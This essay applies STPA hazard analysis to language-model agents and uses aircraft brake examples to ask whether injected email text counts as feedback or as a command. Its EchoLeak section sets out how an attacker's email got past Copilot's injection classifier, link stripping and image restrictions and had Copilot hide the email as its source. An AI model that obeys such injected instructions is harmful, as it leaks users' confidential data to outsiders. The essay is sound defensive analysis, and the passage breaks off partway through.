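# Feedback that also carries commands in language-model agents, and how STPA can model it

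## STPA, language-model agents and prompt injection

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out in advance how a system could cause harm and what must be true to prevent it. Older methods mostly look for parts that might break, whereas STPA looks for unsafe control, meaning commands that a person or machine gives, or fails to give, in circumstances where that leads to harm. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands down to the things they control and receive feedback from them.

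Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to language-model agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a mail client or a search engine, and reads each result before choosing the next call. Tool output and the agent's instructions are both usually text, so an email can contain both information about the world and instructions to the agent. A mixed channel is a path that delivers feedback and can also deliver text the agent treats as a command. Such a channel is awkward to represent in a diagram that has separate arrows for commands and feedback.

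### The control loop

In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start from a single loop. A controller sends control actions (commands meant to reach some goal) to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller's process model is its set of beliefs about the process and the surroundings. Feedback helps keep these beliefs up to date. The control algorithm is the rule that turns the controller's beliefs and the orders it receives into the next control action. The controller may be software or a person. For a person, the algorithm is something like training plus operating procedures.

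The handbook describes the Mars Polar Lander accident, in which the control loop failed although nothing was broken. The lander had to cut its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs reported touchdown. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers could have expected these signals, but the software requirements left them out. The developers had started the software early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In STPA's terms, misleading feedback produced a false process model, and the control algorithm then did what it should do after a landing.

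Real systems stack these control loops. Air traffic control instructs a flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the physical parts, so the crew and the automation are each both a controller and a controlled process. In the diagram, controllers with more authority sit higher, so commands run downward and feedback runs upward. A third kind of arrow, often horizontal, carries other information, for instance between two controllers of equal rank. The arrows show what information can pass, regardless of the physical link that carries it, and do not imply that commands are obeyed.

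### The four steps

STPA begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as two aircraft flying too close together. A fault in one part, such as brake failure, is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and belongs later in the analysis. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.

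Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply this step to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. They derive losses from what each stakeholder values. The user values privacy, for example, so a leak of private information is a loss. In their illustration, which involves no attacker, the agent moves a work meeting and reveals the user's medical appointment to colleagues when explaining why. Their version of STPA then goes from losses to harmful behaviours to requirements, and does not list a control diagram among its steps.

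Drawing that diagram, the control structure, is the second step of the full method. The analyst starts with a few abstract boxes and adds detail where the hazards require it.

The third step takes each control action in the diagram and asks when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four possibilities:

- the controller does not give the command, and a hazard follows;
- the controller gives it, and a hazard follows;
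- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- a continuing command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Each unsafe control action must include the context that makes it unsafe, since designers would not have included a command that was unsafe in every context. The context must describe the actual conditions. A controller's false belief about those conditions is a cause, and analysts identify causes in the fourth step.

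*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own code. One unsafe control action it lists is the oversight team giving the command to kill an agent instance too late, after the agent has produced harmful output.

In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would happen or why a safe one would not take effect. For the late kill command, Carlucci and colleagues suggest a decision procedure that takes too long, and a warning signal that is delayed in a queue or lost before it reaches the team. The handbook groups the causes of unsafe controller behaviour into four categories: the controller physically fails, its control algorithm is inadequate, it receives an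 unsafe control input from another controller, or its process model is wrong. The analyst traces the last two differently, following a wrong process model back along the feedback path to sensors, delays and missing measurements, and an unsafe control input back to the controller that issued it.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older techniques, such as fault trees, STPA found every scenario the older techniques found and many more. They are assessing a method they developed, so relying on their report takes some trust. Carlucci and colleagues, who used the method, add that drawing boundaries and deciding what counts as a controller require judgement, and that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly draw a different structure.

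### Adding deliberate attack

STPA-Sec applies STPA to security, where someone may cause the loss on purpose. Young and Leveson (2013) presented it in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, a paper at a computer security conference. They wanted security analysts to stop treating the threat as the immediate cause of a loss and to look at the structure that had let the system drift into a vulnerable state. They returned to this argument in a 2014 article.

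The handbook leaves the control structure and the search for unsafe control actions as they are, and adds questions about adversaries only when the analyst writes loss scenarios. The analyst then also asks whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw into the control algorithm, and how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback and the commands. Suppose an air-defence crew fires on a friendly aircraft because it believes the aircraft is hostile. A dead transponder or a forged signal could produce that belief, but the unsafe control action and most of the analysis are the same in both cases. This approach suits language-model agents rather well, because an email can mislead an agent through malice or through unlucky wording.

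### What happens inside an agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The program around the model places a system message before the user's request, followed by tool definitions, standing instructions, and notes on which folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission and which directory it is working in. Each message has a role, and the roles carry decreasing weight, from system through developer and user to assistant (the model's own earlier messages). The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which software cuts text for a model.

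Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first outputs a call to a shell command that prints the file. The program runs the command, appends the call and the file's text to the unchanged prompt, and queries the model again with the result. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin calls everything from request to reply a turn, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

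The model produces its next step from the context window, a sequence with a maximum length. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, count user prompts, model responses, calls to outside software and inputs from the agent's own framework among the window's contents. They warn that overfilling the window can make an agent lose track of its task and its safety rules. Doshi and colleagues write that once a program adds a tool output to the context, that output can affect all the reasoning that follows. For example, an email that the agent opens on its third step may still affect its choices on the fortieth.

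The program does keep track of where text comes from. In Bolin's example, the file's text comes back with a label marking it as the output of a particular call. How much the label affects the model's behavior is a separate question that needs to be tested by experiment.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means giving a language model text that overrides its original instructions. Early researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who needs no access to the agent places instructions in material that the agent will read, so that the agent acts on them.

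In some of the attacks Greshake and colleagues describe, the attacker leaves instructions on a web page or in a code repository and waits for a model to retrieve them. An attacker can also email the instructions directly to an assistant that processes the inbox. Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page worked on the model in Microsoft Edge's chat sidebar, which could read the page the user had open, even when the user could not see them. The first injection can be short, because it can tell the model to fetch a larger set of instructions from somewhere else.

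They classified the attacks by the harm done because they expected specific techniques to become outdated quickly. The categories are data theft, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated answers and denial of service. In one malware example, an email client that can both read and send mail could receive an injection and pass it on to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and test applications of their own. They showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would succeed. The systems date from 2023, but the diagnosis has lasted. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They also pointed to incidents in which retrieved text had accidentally set off hostile behaviour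 in a chatbot, so the weakness does not depend on an attacker.

### Placing the agent in the loop

Most of an email assistant fits the STPA diagram. The higher controllers are the developer, who writes the system prompt and picks the tools, and the user, who sets the tasks. The agent is a controller beneath them, and the mailbox is the controlled process. Calls that send, move or delete messages are control actions. The results returned to the agent appear to be feedback.

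Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure for a coding agent. The oversight team and the software engineer are controllers above the agent, and the codebase is the process at the bottom, where the assistant has a mailbox. The engineer and the agent are each both a controller and a controlled process. Every upward arrow in the drawing is feedback.

STPA's model of the inside of a controller fits an agent less well. In the Mars lander, engineers had written the control algorithm into code, and a signal from the legs could change only the process model. Much of an agent's information about a mailbox is text in its context window, and so are the instructions from the developer and the user. The control algorithm, if the term fits at all, is a trained model that processes the whole sequence. Reading an email can change which instructions the agent follows as well as its process model.

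Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's mail. One message says that a supplier's meeting has moved to three o'clock and that the assistant should forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent forwards them. The unsafe control action is that the agent sends the invoices when the recipient has no right to see them. The loss scenario is harder to identify. The lander's software had a false belief about its position, but this agent may have no false belief about the mailbox, since the message is there and does contain those words. The forwarding looks more like the result of an unsafe control input, except that the input came from someone with no authority from either the user or the developer.

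An analyst who draws the email as feedback tends to look for information that is false, late or missing. Drawing it as a command makes the sender another controller above the agent, which no designer intended. The analyst can also draw it as other information, but that doesn't specify what the message can do to the agent. STPA distinguishes commands from feedback by goals and authority, so a message's ability to trigger a response does not determine which it is. The meeting time and the request for invoices reached the agent in one message, through one tool call, so it is unclear which arrow the email belongs on.

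## How STPA tells a command from feedback in an aircraft brake controller

STPA has a test for deciding whether an input is a command or feedback. Leveson and Thomas explain it in their handbook alongside a long worked example, the wheel brakes of an airliner. Almost every signal in the example has one narrow meaning, which makes it a good baseline for the harder case of an agent that reads email. However, one signal is both a command and feedback.

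### The brake system and its arrows

In this part of the diagram, the flight crew are at the top, the wheel brakes are at the bottom, and a computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is between them. The BSCU applies the brakes when the crew ask for braking, pulses them if the aircraft skids, and brakes automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff. The crew must arm this automatic function, called Autobrake, beforehand. They decide when to brake and by which method. They also monitor the BSCU, and if it malfunctions they can switch it off and work the brakes directly, so a command can skip a level of the hierarchy.

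Besides the downward commands and upward feedback, the diagram has a third class of arrow. Leveson and Thomas define it only as inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback. Examples include a satellite position signal that reaches the aircraft's automation from outside and data that one aircraft broadcasts to another.

The arrows represent information, not physical links, so a data bus that carried both brake commands and wheel speeds would appear as two arrows. STPA can therefore model commands and feedback that share a wire, provided the receiving computer can tell them apart.

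### Goal, supervision and authority

Commands and feedback can both make the receiver do something, so Leveson and Thomas reject this as a way to tell them apart. A command to open a valve makes the valve open, and feedback reporting a high temperature can make a controller turn on a fan.

Control differs from feedback first in its purpose. A controller makes decisions to reach a goal, whereas a temperature sensor can work without one. A controller also typically supervises the things below it. It monitors them, is better placed to judge how they are doing, and steps in when the higher goal is at risk. In the braking example, goals are broader at higher levels. The BSCU only has to brake when it detects a landing. The crew decide when to land and try to avoid a rough landing. Air traffic control has to keep many aircraft apart while moving as much traffic as it can, and a single crew may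 not know how their flight contributes to that.

Finally, a controller has authority over what it controls. The handbook's example is a pilot who declares an emergency. Air traffic control must respond, perhaps by clearing a runway and moving other aircraft, but the declaration is still feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control and do not manage the airspace. Pilots have final authority over their own aircraft and may disobey an instruction when safety requires it, but the instruction is still a command.

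In aviation, purpose, supervision and authority nearly always belong to the same party, so Leveson and Thomas have no need to rank them. An attacker who forges a signal to an aircraft, however, has a purpose and may supervise by watching the result and adjusting, but has no authority. The handbook treats the attacker as a possible cause of wrong commands or feedback, and does not draw them as a controller.

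### A brake pedal as command and as feedback

To work out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst starts from its responsibilities, asks what it must believe in order to carry them out, and then looks for information that could support each belief. For the BSCU, Leveson and Thomas arrive at this:

| Responsibility | Belief required | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew request it | The crew have requested braking | Brake pedal applied |
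| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit (a motion sensor) |
| Brake automatically after a landing or abandoned takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the crew have abandoned the takeoff | Weight on wheels, angle of the throttle lever |

The first row of the table above lists the brake pedal as a source of feedback for the BSCU, although, by the test of goal and authority, a pilot who presses it is giving a command. An appendix to the handbook also lists manual braking with the pedals among the crew's control actions and describes how it can be unsafe, such as pressing too lightly, before touchdown or during a normal takeoff.

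Both entries are reasonable. The crew have the authority to order braking, but the BSCU has to detect the order from a signal, much as it detects a skid. The resulting belief is about who wants what, rather than the physical state of the aircraft. Similarly, pilots move the throttle lever to command the engines, and the BSCU uses the lever's angle as evidence that they have abandoned the takeoff.

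A command can therefore enter a process model as a belief about who asked for what. This is fairly safe in a cockpit because the pedal signal shows only that someone has pressed the pedal, and engineers have decided in advance what a press means and who can make one. The belief that the crew asked for braking is only as reliable as the assumption that nobody else can produce the signal.

### The controller as two functions

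Leveson and Thomas give the control algorithm of an automated controller two functions, which are to keep its models of the world accurate and to generate control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of teaching slides, divides the work in the same way. Both sources leave this in words. A simple way to write it is:

- *beliefs* = update(*earlier beliefs*, *feedback*)
- *action* = rule(*beliefs*, *orders*)

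*An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) describes a thermostat that checks whether a room is at a commanded set point and acts if it isn't. The measured temperature is feedback that changes the thermostat's belief about the room, while the set point is a command that enters its decision rule directly. Real controllers also use their own past commands, for instance by assuming that a command has worked and updating their beliefs to match.

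The analyst could treat the brake pedal as feedback or as a command from the crew, and the brakes would come on in both cases. If the pedal is feedback, the update function produces the belief that the crew have requested braking, and the rule issues a brake command based on that belief. If the pedal is a command, the rule issues the brake command directly in response to it.

Beliefs and commands can also conflict, and the control rule then determines which prevails. Thomas uses the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 as an example. The tyres disintegrated during takeoff and the pilots tried to stop. Debris had damaged the sensors that confirm that the landing gear is on the ground, so the computer's process model showed the aircraft as in flight. The software did not allow reverse thrust in that state, so it ignored the pilots' commands for it and increased forward thrust instead. Four people died.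 Thomas stresses that the computer operated exactly as its designers intended. The pilots' command was genuine and they were authorized to give it, but the rule put a false belief ahead of it.

Engineers write both functions for a machine like the BSCU before the aircraft flies. A sensor reading changes the data the functions work on, but not the functions themselves. This distinction matters a good deal when someone forges the readings.

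### A false wheel speed

Suppose an aircraft lands with Autobrake armed. The BSCU needs evidence of touchdown, such as the wheels starting to spin, but the wheel-speed signal stays low. The update function takes in the low speed and keeps the belief that the aircraft is still in the air. The rule doesn't call for braking in the air, so the BSCU sends no command, and the aircraft doesn't slow down enough on the runway.

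Leveson and Thomas list several ways the touchdown indication can go missing by accident. The wheels may slide on a film of water without spinning up, a filter may delay the signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting indications of whether the aircraft is on the ground, or a sensor may fail. They add that an attacker might forge a low wheel speed, flood the link so that the true reading arrives late, block the true reading, or cut the power to the sensors. As in the air-defence example, the unsafe control action is the same with or without an attacker.

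A false reading can also cause the opposite error. While the anti-skid function is working, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero. If the update function treats this as a stop, the BSCU will not brake even though the aircraft is still moving fast.

The classical attack on a control loop is to forge sensor data. The attacker chooses the readings, and through them the controller's beliefs, but cannot change the rule that turns beliefs and orders into actions. The attacker can therefore cause any action that the rule gives for some set of beliefs under the orders in force, but no other action. Leveson and Thomas do not state this limit, but it follows from their account as long as both the rule and the function that turns readings into beliefs are fixed.

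Even with this limit, a spoofer might wreck the aircraft if they could trigger unsafe braking at the wrong moment. The handbook's partial table lists six unsafe versions of the BSCU's brake command alone, including braking during a normal takeoff and braking harder on one side than the other. But no wheel speed reading can make the BSCU move the flaps or transmit the passenger list, because its rule has no such responses. A reading also can't change what later readings mean. Engineers can therefore list the BSCU's responses in advance and ask which false readings would trigger each one.

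An attacker who can change the BSCU's functions is not bound by this limit. Leveson and Thomas note that some aircraft can receive new software over the internet without involving the pilots or even the airline's maintenance staff. A programming error that let a malformed message run as code would have a similar effect. Both routes are separate from the BSCU's ordinary feedback and have their own defences, and the analyst can examine them on their own. A wheel-speed reading normally arrives as a number, and the BSCU treats it as one throughout.

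### Four questions for finding loss scenarios

In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) searches for causes by asking a fixed set of questions, one for each part of the control loop. The analyst starts with an unsafe control action. In this example, Autobrake gives no brake command during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it. Most of the answers below come from the handbook's braking scenarios.

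- **Controller:** why would the BSCU withhold the command even though its input correctly showed a landing roll? It may have sent a brake command earlier and assumed that the command worked, so that its process model has the aircraft already braking.
- **Feedback:** why would the input fail to show a landing roll when the aircraft is in one? The wheels may be sliding on water, or an attacker may have forged a low wheel speed.
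- **Control path:** if the BSCU does send the command, why might the brakes not receive it? There may be a wiring error, or an attacker may have blocked the message.
- **Controlled process:** if the brakes do receive the command, why might they fail to respond? A leak may have left too little hydraulic pressure.

For the control path and the controlled process, the analyst assumes that the BSCU has acted correctly and looks for ways the aircraft could still behave as if it hadn't. Under each question, Thomas has the analyst look for causes both with and without a breakdown. The search for causes without a breakdown is easy to neglect, but it is the one that would have identified the problem of the sliding wheels, where a working sensor reports an accurate speed.

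The controller question usually needs more detail, so Thomas draws the controller's parts: how it interprets inputs, what it believes, how it decides, what mode it is in and what it is responsible for. Orders and feedback are separate inputs in this drawing. Thomas allows for responsibilities that designers fix in advance, that another controller sets during operation, or that the controller develops and changes by itself. The BSCU's responsibilities are almost entirely fixed in advance, although the crew can arm and disarm Autobrake.

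Under Thomas's rule, an analyst working on the controller question stops at the controller's boundary, after identifying which input would lead to the unsafe action. The next step depends on whether the arrow for that input is labelled as feedback or as a command. The analyst examines suspect feedback under the feedback question, and takes an unsafe command from another controller back to the third step of STPA.

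Thomas says the four kinds of scenario were already in the handbook and that he made the search for them more systematic. He reports that every trial of the new process, in fields from nuclear power to online software, found important scenarios that people had missed. One trial found catastrophic flaws in real aircraft control systems after certification, just before they went into operation. Thomas developed the method himself, and his slides present these results without the underlying analyses. He acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to teach.

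### Putting a signal on the wrong arrow

Leveson and Thomas say that a wrong label is usually not a serious mistake, even though the label determines where the analyst looks. In their example, an analyst draws a command as feedback. The third step covers only commands, so the analyst does not consider at that point what happens when this one is missing or late. In the fourth step, the analyst looks for missing or late feedback, examines the signal, and finds the same scenarios.

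The brake pedal example supports the handbook's argument. An analyst who draws the pedal as a command finds, in the third step, that the crew might not press it, or might press it too late, when Autobrake is not providing enough braking. An analyst who draws it as feedback finds, in the fourth step, that the "pedal applied" signal might reach the BSCU late or not at all. Either way, the aircraft fails to slow down. The handbook's argument mentions only missing and delayed signals, but it also applies to a signal that is present when it shouldn't be. This would be the crew braking during takeoff if the pedal is drawn as a command, or a false indication that they have pressed it, which an attacker could forge, if it is drawn as feedback.

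The two analyses differ slightly. An analyst who draws the pedal as a command will probably spend more time on why a pilot would press it at the wrong moment, including the pilot's training, procedures and beliefs, while one who draws it as feedback will spend more on sensors and wiring. Either can find the causes the other focuses on by continuing to ask where the signal came from, so the handbook's "usually" seems fair.

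The reassurance holds for the pedal because its signal has the same few possible effects whether it is labelled a command or feedback. It can lead the BSCU to brake when it shouldn't or not to brake when it should, and both steps cover those effects. An email to a language-model agent may not meet this condition, and the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot is a good test case.

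## The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft Copilot

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organization's emails, files and chats. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could pass confidential data to the outsider, even if the employee had never opened the email. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

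*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study based on public material and does not reproduce the attack.

### From an email to a leak

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files and chats and puts what it finds into the model's context window with the question. The attacker therefore needed the search to return the email. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections disguised as guides to common office subjects, such as staff leave, so that many questions would match some part of it. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

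The passages contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot put the image in its answer. The chat window then requested the image automatically, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server.

Microsoft had safeguards along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The chat page loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The email also told its recipient not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't cite the email.

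Some retellings, including Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review*, describe the text as invisible. In Ravia's account, the attacker disguised the instructions through their wording, and someone who opened the email could have thought the request was meant for them.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts.

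Stripping the links blocks this way of leaking data, but an outsider's email can still enter the same context window as the user's question unless someone excludes it. Microsoft's notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) announced another command-injection flaw in Copilot that could disclose information. Its one-sentence description does not give the attack route, so that flaw may not have involved email.

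### Copilot's control structure

None of these accounts uses STPA, but they describe enough of the system to draw an ordinary control structure. Microsoft is at the top because it writes Copilot's standing instructions and sets the filters. The user also has authority over Copilot and commands it by asking questions. Below Copilot are the chat window and the organization's stores of mail, files and chats. Copilot's control actions are to search the stores and to display an answer. The search results, including the attacker's email, return to Copilot as feedback, but the attacker does not appear in the structure as a controller.

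The unsafe control action is that Copilot displays an answer containing an image address with confidential data in it, when the address points outside the organization and the chat window will fetch the image. An analyst could find this in STPA's third step without thinking of an attack, but only after noticing that displaying an answer can also transmit data, which is easy to overlook. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so a list of its tools would have shown no obvious way for data to leave the organization.

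The diagram does quickly reveal that the people above Copilot had no command that would stop the leak and no feedback that it was happening. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. The user would have seen at most a broken image.

### Putting Thomas's questions to an authentic email

An analyst can now ask Thomas's four questions about this unsafe action. For the question about feedback, Thomas lists common causes such as missing, late, corrupted, incomplete or conflicting information. None of these applied to the email. The attacker had sent it, it was in the mailbox, and the search returned its text unaltered and in time for the answer.

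The email's headings were made to look like office guides, and the compliance reason it gave was false. An analyst who asked why the search had returned such an irrelevant passage would find the headings and might recommend a better search. But these falsehoods only helped the email get retrieved and go unmentioned. The damage came from an instruction to copy out secrets. An instruction is neither true nor false, so checking feedback against the world can't show anything wrong with it.

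The handbook's security questions come closer, because they cover whether an adversary could inject feedback. An analyst could count the email as injected, but mailboxes are meant to accept messages from strangers, so every other outside email would count as injected too.

The questions about the control path and the controlled process assume that the model produced a safe answer, but in EchoLeak the answer was already unsafe. They are still somewhat useful because they lead the analyst to examine the chat window, which fetches images automatically.

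EchoLeak fits the controller question best because Copilot acted unsafely even though its input correctly reported what was in the mailbox. Thomas then has the analyst ask why the controller would make such a decision. Possible causes include other inputs, and one of his sample answers is that the controller also received something that made the action appear reasonable. For EchoLeak, an analyst could identify the email as that input.

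The analysis goes wrong at the next step, because Thomas's stopping rule requires the analyst to follow the email according to its label, "feedback". That leads back to the feedback question, where the analyst has already found nothing wrong with the email. If the label had been "command", the analyst would have returned to the third step and asked who gave the command and when it would be unsafe. The controller question allows for inputs from other controllers, but it doesn't prompt the analyst to ask who else can give commands along a path that the diagram shows as feedback only.

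Other methods have similar trouble. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines using STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of security threat, to review an email assistant. The reviewer checks the mail intake, search, model and tool connections one at a time, and each passes because it does what its designers intended. This imagined review is not evidence about what Microsoft did. STPA ought to do better, since its developers designed it for accidents in which no component fails.

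### The agent as a single function

The brake controller needed two functions, an update and a rule. None of the sources writes an agent in the same notation, but the loop described earlier, in which the model receives everything as one sequence, gives this form:

- *context* = *developer's instructions* + *user's request* + *retrieved text* + *earlier output*
- *next output* = model(*context*)

The plus signs mean only that the program joins the pieces of text. In the classical form, orders have their own input to the rule, and feedback can influence the rule only by changing a belief. The agent receives both orders and feedback through one input. Schneider describes this in a talk as having "no privileged instruction port". The program can mark which text came from an email, but the mark is also part of the context.

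This removes the limit on what a forger can achieve. Suppose an attacker controls the feedback and the genuine orders stay the same. The attacker can then cause:

- **in the brake controller:** any action equal to rule(update(*beliefs*, *f*), *orders*) for some sensor reading *f*;
- **in the agent:** any output that model(*instructions* + *request* + *t* + *earlier output*) can produce for some text *t*.

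Both sets of functions are fixed while the system runs, and the EchoLeak email did not alter Copilot's model. But the text *t* can itself act as a command, while *f* is only a number. Even if the genuine commands stay fixed, an attacker can therefore do more than have them carried out at the wrong time. The remaining limits are what the model can write and what the surrounding software will do with it.

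Engineers also cannot list Copilot's responses in advance, as they can the brake controller's. No one designed Copilot to build an image address from a company's secrets. It could do so because the model can write almost any text and the chat window acts on some of it.

If training made a model ignore every instruction in retrieved text, its single function would still give the same results as a separate update function and rule. But the function's form doesn't guarantee this, so testing the model is the only way to find out.

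### The email as feedback to a flawed algorithm

An analyst could keep the email as feedback and place the fault in Copilot's control algorithm for acting on it. The best argument for this is the handbook's test of authority, since an outsider has no right to direct Copilot. The email is good evidence of what its sender wants, so Copilot should have treated the request as a fact about the sender and acted only on the user's question.

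Leveson and Thomas's handbook also covers this kind of mistake, in which a controller receives correct feedback but takes it to represent something else. They count it as a flaw in the process model rather than in the control algorithm. That distinction is hard to apply when a single function serves as both. An analyst can say that Copilot wrongly believed the user wanted the data in an image address, or that its control algorithm gave weight to a stranger's request. Both explanations put the fault inside Copilot, and no experiment described in these accounts would distinguish them.

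On this reading, the same flaw could also cause accidents, with no attacker involved. A colleague might email a request to gather the confidential project files, meaning it for a person, and Copilot might act on it while answering someone's question.

It leads the analyst to look for whatever makes Copilot obey retrieved text, and for ways to train or filter that behaviour out. Reddy and Gujral suggest that developers could mark external text and instruct the model to treat it as having no authority, train the model on malicious and harmless examples, or have a second model screen its inputs and outputs. They did not test these measures thoroughly, and they say their table of which defence should block which step is theoretical.

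This reading makes the constraint hard to write. "Copilot must not follow instructions in emails" forbids too much. Suppose an assistant's user says, "Do what Anna asks in her last message." The user has given Anna some authority, and the assistant now has to follow Anna's request without following a stranger's paragraph pasted underneath it. Engineers could add a missing condition to the brake controller's software and check that it was there, but they can't add this one to a trained model as a line of code. An analysis that stops at "inadequate control algorithm" may therefore produce a requirement that nobody can show Copilot meets.

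### The sender as an undrawn controller

The other option is to treat the attacker as a controller that the analyst left out of the diagram. The sender of the EchoLeak email meets the handbook's test of purpose, having wanted data, decided which data to ask for and where it should go, and arranged for the answer to hide its source. The attacker also had feedback, because an image request arriving at the attacker's server showed that the instructions had worked. If no request came, the attacker could send a better email. From the attacker's side, this is a complete control loop with Copilot as the controlled process.

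Authority is the only feature of a controller that the attacker lacks. The handbook allows for controllers who have authority but are ignored, whereas in EchoLeak, Copilot obeyed someone who had no authority. An analyst who wants to predict what will happen, rather than establish who is entitled to make it happen, has reason to include the attacker in the diagram.

Security people already talk about the case this way. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, quotes Microsoft's description of it as "Ai command injection". Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it. Microsoft's wording is only weak support, because command injection is a standard category of software flaw and Microsoft was not choosing between arrows in STPA. Ravia's comparison is more helpful because it shows that the sender gained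 the use of Copilot's access.

An analyst who treats the sender as a controller would return to the third step and ask who can write to this path and what they can order. Anyone who can email an employee can write to it, and they can potentially order anything that Copilot can do with that employee's access. The analyst would also ask what happens when the sender's orders conflict with the user's, and how results could travel back to the sender.

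The proposed defenses aim to limit what Copilot can do once it has read a stranger's text. Reddy and Gujral suggest using only internal sources by default, including external messages only when the user explicitly asks, and requiring consent for external actions. Schneider adopts the programmer Simon Willison's rule that no session should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Developers can enforce such measures in ordinary software around the model, without first making the model immune to injected instructions.

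This reading also has drawbacks. A higher position in an STPA diagram means more authority, so a thief drawn above Copilot appears to be someone it ought to obey. The diagram would also need a controller for everyone who can send an email, although one box labelled "outside senders" would probably be enough. More seriously, some text has no controller behind it, so an analyst who looks only for adversaries would miss it. For example, an old newsletter that tells readers to forward it to everyone they know might lead an assistant to do so years later, when nobody has any goal involving that assistant.

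By the handbook's test, the email is feedback because its sender has no authority over Copilot. But treating the sender as a controller missing from the diagram leads to better questions. An analyst can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping the email as feedback and analyzing any instructions it might contain in STPA's third step, as if a controller had issued them. This also covers the newsletter, because the analyst asks what commands the text could contain before asking who wrote it.

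### When a wrong label matters

Leveson and Thomas say that a wrong label usually does little harm, and this is still true of much of what arrives by email. If a message about a rescheduled meeting arrives late or not at all, the analyst will find the problem whether the arrow is labeled "feedback" or "command".

Their argument relies on the signal being the same known item under either label, as the brake pedal's signal is. An email is a container, and nobody had listed the order to put secrets into an image address as something it might hold. An analyst who labels the email as feedback skips the step of asking what someone could order through it. In the next step, the analyst checks whether the email is missing, late or wrong, but doesn't examine the order inside.

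The opposite mistake, labeling feedback as a command, does less harm. If an analyst wrongly draws all email as commands from its senders, they still ask in the third step what happens if an email doesn't come, comes when it shouldn't, or comes at the wrong time. The analyst therefore still finds the problems caused by late or missing information. They also find those caused by false information, because a message with the wrong meeting time counts as one that causes harm by arriving. When a path carries free text and the analyst is unsure of the label, "command" is the safer guess.

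Leveson and Thomas wrote "usually", so EchoLeak doesn't refute them. Thomas's slides also include a fill-in form for feedback that causes harm by being present. An analyst could arrive at EchoLeak by completing it with "an email containing instructions", but only if they already suspected that Copilot might obey such an email. None of these accounts mentions an STPA of Copilot from before the attack, so it is unclear whether a real team would have suspected this in 2024. How strongly a team should suspect a model today depends on how often it follows instructions in text that it should only read, which researchers have measured.

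## Experiments on whether models keep data and instructions apart

Language models tested in 2024 often followed instructions in text that they should have treated only as data. By autumn 2026 the best models resisted most attacks in standard tests, though an attacker with several attempts still sometimes succeeded.

### One sequence of tokens

The program around an agent can distinguish the user's request from an email, but it passes both to the model as one sequence of tokens. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "forward" has the same embedding in a stranger's email as in the user's request. The model's layers then pass information between positions, so each token's numbers come to reflect the text around it. The model predicts the next token from the resulting numbers.

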